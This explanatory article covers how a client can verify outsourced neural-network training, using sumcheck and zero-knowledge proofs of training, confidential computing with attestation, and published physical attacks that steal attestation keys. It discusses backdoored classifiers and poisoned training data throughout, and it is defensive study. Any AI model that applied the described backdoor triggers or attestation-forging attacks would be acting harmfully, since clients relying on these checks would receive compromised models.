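Most of the computation in a neural network consists of long sums of products. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) explains the sumcheck protocol, which lets a client check such a sum in a few short rounds.

Suppose the trainer claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. These are the values of f(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab when a and b are each 0 or 1.

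1. The trainer adds the two values of b together and sends h(a) = 8 + a. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The client picks a random number, say a = 4, for which h gives 12. The trainer sends k(b) = f(4, b) = −1 + 14b, and the client checks that k(0) + k(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
3. The client picks another random number, say b = 2, for which k gives 27. It checks against the commitment that f(4, 2) is indeed 27.

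A trainer that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the client's random number. The trainer would then have to defend another false claim in the next round.

Checking a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. If the formula has n variables, none raised to a power above d, and the calculation is modulo a prime q, a false claim passes with a probability of at most nd/q. For n = 20, d = 2 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 used in some SafetyNets tests, this probability is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. In many systems the trainer derives the "random" numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages, so it can save the exchange in a file that anyone can check later.

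### What zero-knowledge hides

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the hidden data and weights except that they satisfy the constraints. It does not necessarily hide the architecture, which both parties in zkDL agree on beforehand. This secrecy helps when a company must convince a regulator without handing over its images or model.

A client that supplies the images and receives the weights needs much less secrecy from the proof. It could accept a proof that hides nothing, but this would probably save little, since the zkDL paper describes the extra overhead of a secret sumcheck as negligible for large computations.

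If the trainer uses its own images and keeps them secret, the client cannot search them for suspicious marks. *ZkAudit*, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), partly solves this problem. The trainer proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and an auditor can later request any calculation on that data, along with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could request a count of the stop signs labelled "speed limit", but would have to think of that check first.

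### Why training is harder to prove than a prediction

To prove that a prediction was computed correctly, a company has to prove one pass through a network with fixed weights. For a training update, it must also prove the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and the change to every weight. A full training run has thousands of these updates, and each depends on the one before.

Every intermediate value also becomes part of the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one update to a small add-on for a seven-billion-weight language model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the program handled one layer at a time.

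The arithmetic is also slow. Graphics processors are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The processor has to build each long multiplication from several short ones, and the circuits that make it fast at training go mostly unused.

### From verified predictions to proofs of training

SafetyNets shares two authors, Gu and Garg, with BadNets. It covers the case where a cloud company runs a client's already trained network and might return false answers. Both the client and the company know the weights, and the client uses the sumcheck protocol to verify each batch of answers.

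The largest SafetyNets test used a speech-recognition network whose layer sizes imply about 12 million weights. Generating the proofs added 5% to the server's running time. The client checked the answers 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, with the largest savings on large batches. But the network had to square its values instead of using ReLU, and squaring made the constraints much simpler. SafetyNets also cannot detect mistakes that come from the model itself. If a backdoored network classifies a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the check still succeeds because the server ran the network correctly.

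Early proofs of training covered much smaller models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues defined what such a proof should guarantee, and their practical version covered logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers. VeriML, another early system, handled a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), generating a VeriML proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took 1.2 seconds. The original computation took only 1.5 seconds, so a client would have saved very little time by checking the proof instead of running the computation.

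zkDL proved updates to a network with about 10 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Proving the calculations one after another took 49 seconds per update. zkDL instead stacks similar calculations from different layers and updates and proves them together. With 1,024 updates in each group, the average fell to 0.86 seconds. The network was fully connected, though, and convolutions need a different kind of sumcheck that does not combine easily with the rest.

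Checking a zkDL proof took 0.19 seconds per update, so the client's work grows with the length of the training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, in which each new proof covers the latest update and also confirms that the previous proof was valid. The client therefore checks only the last proof, which takes 130 milliseconds however many updates came before. But the trainer needs 15 minutes to prove each update on VGG-11, a convolutional network.

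The table also includes figures for later systems from Xia and colleagues and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used different hardware and batch sizes, so the figures show the scale of the overhead but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Network | Weights | Proving time per update | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | Fully connected, speech | About 12 million | Predictions only: 5% extra server time | Under 8 kB per batch of 2,048 | 1/8 to 1/82 of running the network |
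| zkDL | Fully connected, photographs | 10 million | 0.86 s | About 9 kB per update, with commitments | 0.19 s per update |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, convolutional | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, convolutional | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, add-on only | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | Not reported | Not reported |
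| VFT | Language model, add-on only | Not reported | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |

VeriLoRA and VFT both leave the original language model unchanged and train only a small add-on, so their figures do not mean that anyone can prove the full training of a model with 13 billion weights. Even for the add-on alone, a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports the VFT figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model.

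### Proving a result instead of the training

Some newer work avoids having to prove every update. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the finished model is to the optimum.

zkLLMPoT, the system of Liang and colleagues, proves how well a finished language model does on a test. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test examples, and the trainer proves the score. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving took 41 to 59 seconds and checking less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, and they leave out the initial commitment, which took two to three and a half minutes.

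A cryptographic version of the ordinary acceptance test stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test or lying about the score, but it is no better than the ordinary test at exposing a backdoor trigger.

### What a full training run would cost

The Kaizen figure gives a rough idea of the cost for a road-sign classifier. Suppose the client trains on the 39,209 images of the German traffic-sign collection for 30 epochs, using a network like the VGG-11 in the Kaizen tests and the same batch size of 16. Each epoch then has 2,451 updates, and the whole run has 73,530. At 15 minutes each,

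73,530 × 15 minutes ≈ 18,400 hours, or about 2.1 years

This estimate assumes that one machine produces all the proofs and that every update takes as long as the published average. Several machines could share the work, but the client would still pay for roughly the same amount of computing. Larger images or a larger network would raise the cost.

By zkDL's figures, training with a batch size of 64 requires 18,390 updates, which would take about 4.4 hours to prove and one hour to check. These figures are for a fully connected network, which is a poor choice for recognizing road signs because it lacks convolutional filters. Nobody has shown that the training of a convolutional network can be proved as quickly.

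A client could reduce the cost by outsourcing only the last stage of training. If it downloads a network it trusts and has the trainer adapt the final layers, training needs fewer updates and each one changes fewer weights. The proof would cover only the adaptation, not the downloaded network.

### Which arithmetic the proof covers

Proofs such as zkDL's cover training with scaled whole numbers, while trainers normally use floating-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof verifies a substitute for the real computation. A client can address this by accepting only the weights from the whole-number training and testing their accuracy as usual. It must also check that the file it receives matches the final commitment.

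Training the largest AI models entirely in whole numbers would be impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of such training by about 500,000. In their own design, the trainer commits to intermediate values during normal training and later proves a random sample of the steps, with constraints that reproduce the processor's rounding. They project that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. The system does not exist yet, and they list 13 problems researchers still have to solve.

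### Confidential computing

With attested hardware, the trainer runs the ordinary training program on a processor that shields the program from the rest of the machine, an approach called confidential computing. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the server's owner should not be able to read or usefully change its contents. Some NVIDIA graphics processors offer similar protection and exchange encrypted data with the protected virtual machine.

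Isolation alone does not tell the client what is running inside. For that, it needs attestation:

1. The trainer starts the protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The client sends a new random number, so that the trainer cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version of its internal software, the client's random number and a public key created inside the virtual machine. The graphics processor signs a report of its own.
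4. The client checks that the signing keys belong to genuine chips, using certificates from the manufacturers, and that the internal software has no known flaws. It compares the measurement with the hash of the training program it approved.
5. Only then does the client encrypt its images with the public key from the report and send them.

When training ends, the program can sign a list of the hashes of the images, the settings and the finished weights. If the chip's keys have stayed secret, this signature ties the model to a particular program, which an ordinary file signature does not do.

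The program must record the images and settings, because the measurement covers only the software loaded at the start. If the approved program reads its learning rate or a list of extra images from an unmeasured file, the trainer can change that file without changing the measurement. Akgül and colleagues suggest combining both methods, using protected hardware to control access to the data and a proof to cover the calculations.

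Protected training uses the processor's normal arithmetic, so it avoids most of the extra computation that a proof requires, and Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast. The extra time comes mainly from encrypting data that leaves a protected chip. For a small classifier on one graphics processor, this data is mostly the training images. A job spread over several processors also exchanges gradients at every update, which can slow it down much more if the connections between them cannot encrypt at full speed. The client can measure the slowdown before ordering the full run by timing a few hundred updates with the protection on and off.

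### Physical attacks on attestation

The SafetyNets paper warned in 2017 that trusted hardware requires faith in the manufacturer and in the chip's resistance to tampering. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke protections on Intel or AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the server. Using TEE.fail, the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from current processors. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that passes the client's checks while the job runs without protection. The researchers showed that this could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA graphics processors.

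Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, which leaves the server's owner responsible for keeping attackers away from the machines. This arrangement may be reasonable when a client fears hackers or other customers of the same cloud, but it helps much less when the suspected attacker is a trainer who owns the servers.

A client can reduce this risk by requiring the trainer to rent protected machines from a separate cloud company. The trainer then controls the job but has no physical access to the hardware, so it would need help from someone inside the data centre to tamper with it. The client also needs evidence of where the machine is, because a basic attestation report shows that the chip is genuine but not which building it is in.

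Besides the risk from physical access, AI programs on trusted hardware have remained exposed to weaknesses in the processor's internal design and to attacks from the host machine, according to recent work cited by Su and colleagues. A manufacturer can fix some of these flaws with an update, and the client should reject reports from chips that lack the update.

### What the client has to trust

| | Cryptographic proof | Attested hardware |
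|---|---|---|
| The client relies on | Mathematical problems staying hard, and correct constraints and software | The chip maker, its keys and the physical security of the data centre |
| A dishonest trainer would need | A flaw in the proof system or the program that implements it | A stolen key, a flaw in the chip or physical access to the server |
| Arithmetic | Usually scaled whole numbers | The processor's normal arithmetic |
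| Extra cost for the trainer | From about a second to 15 minutes per update, for 10 million weights | Mostly the encryption of data that leaves a chip |

The mathematical assumptions behind cryptographic proofs have long been studied, but the software is new and the security definitions can be incomplete. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines zkCNN, a system that proves the predictions and accuracy of convolutional networks, and finds that its developers never defined what security the accuracy proof should provide. A client would need an independent expert to review the constraints before relying on such a system. A client using attested hardware cannot review the chip itself, and only a few companies make suitable chips.

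For a road-sign classifier today, attested hardware in a data centre that the trainer cannot enter is more practical than a cryptographic proof of training. Spending two years generating a proof would be hard to justify when the client could train the model in-house in much less time.

Like replay, neither method reveals poison in the agreed data. They also don't show that the agreed code is harmless. A protected processor will correctly hash any program, including one that secretly adds triggered images, so the client has to examine the code before it approves the hash.
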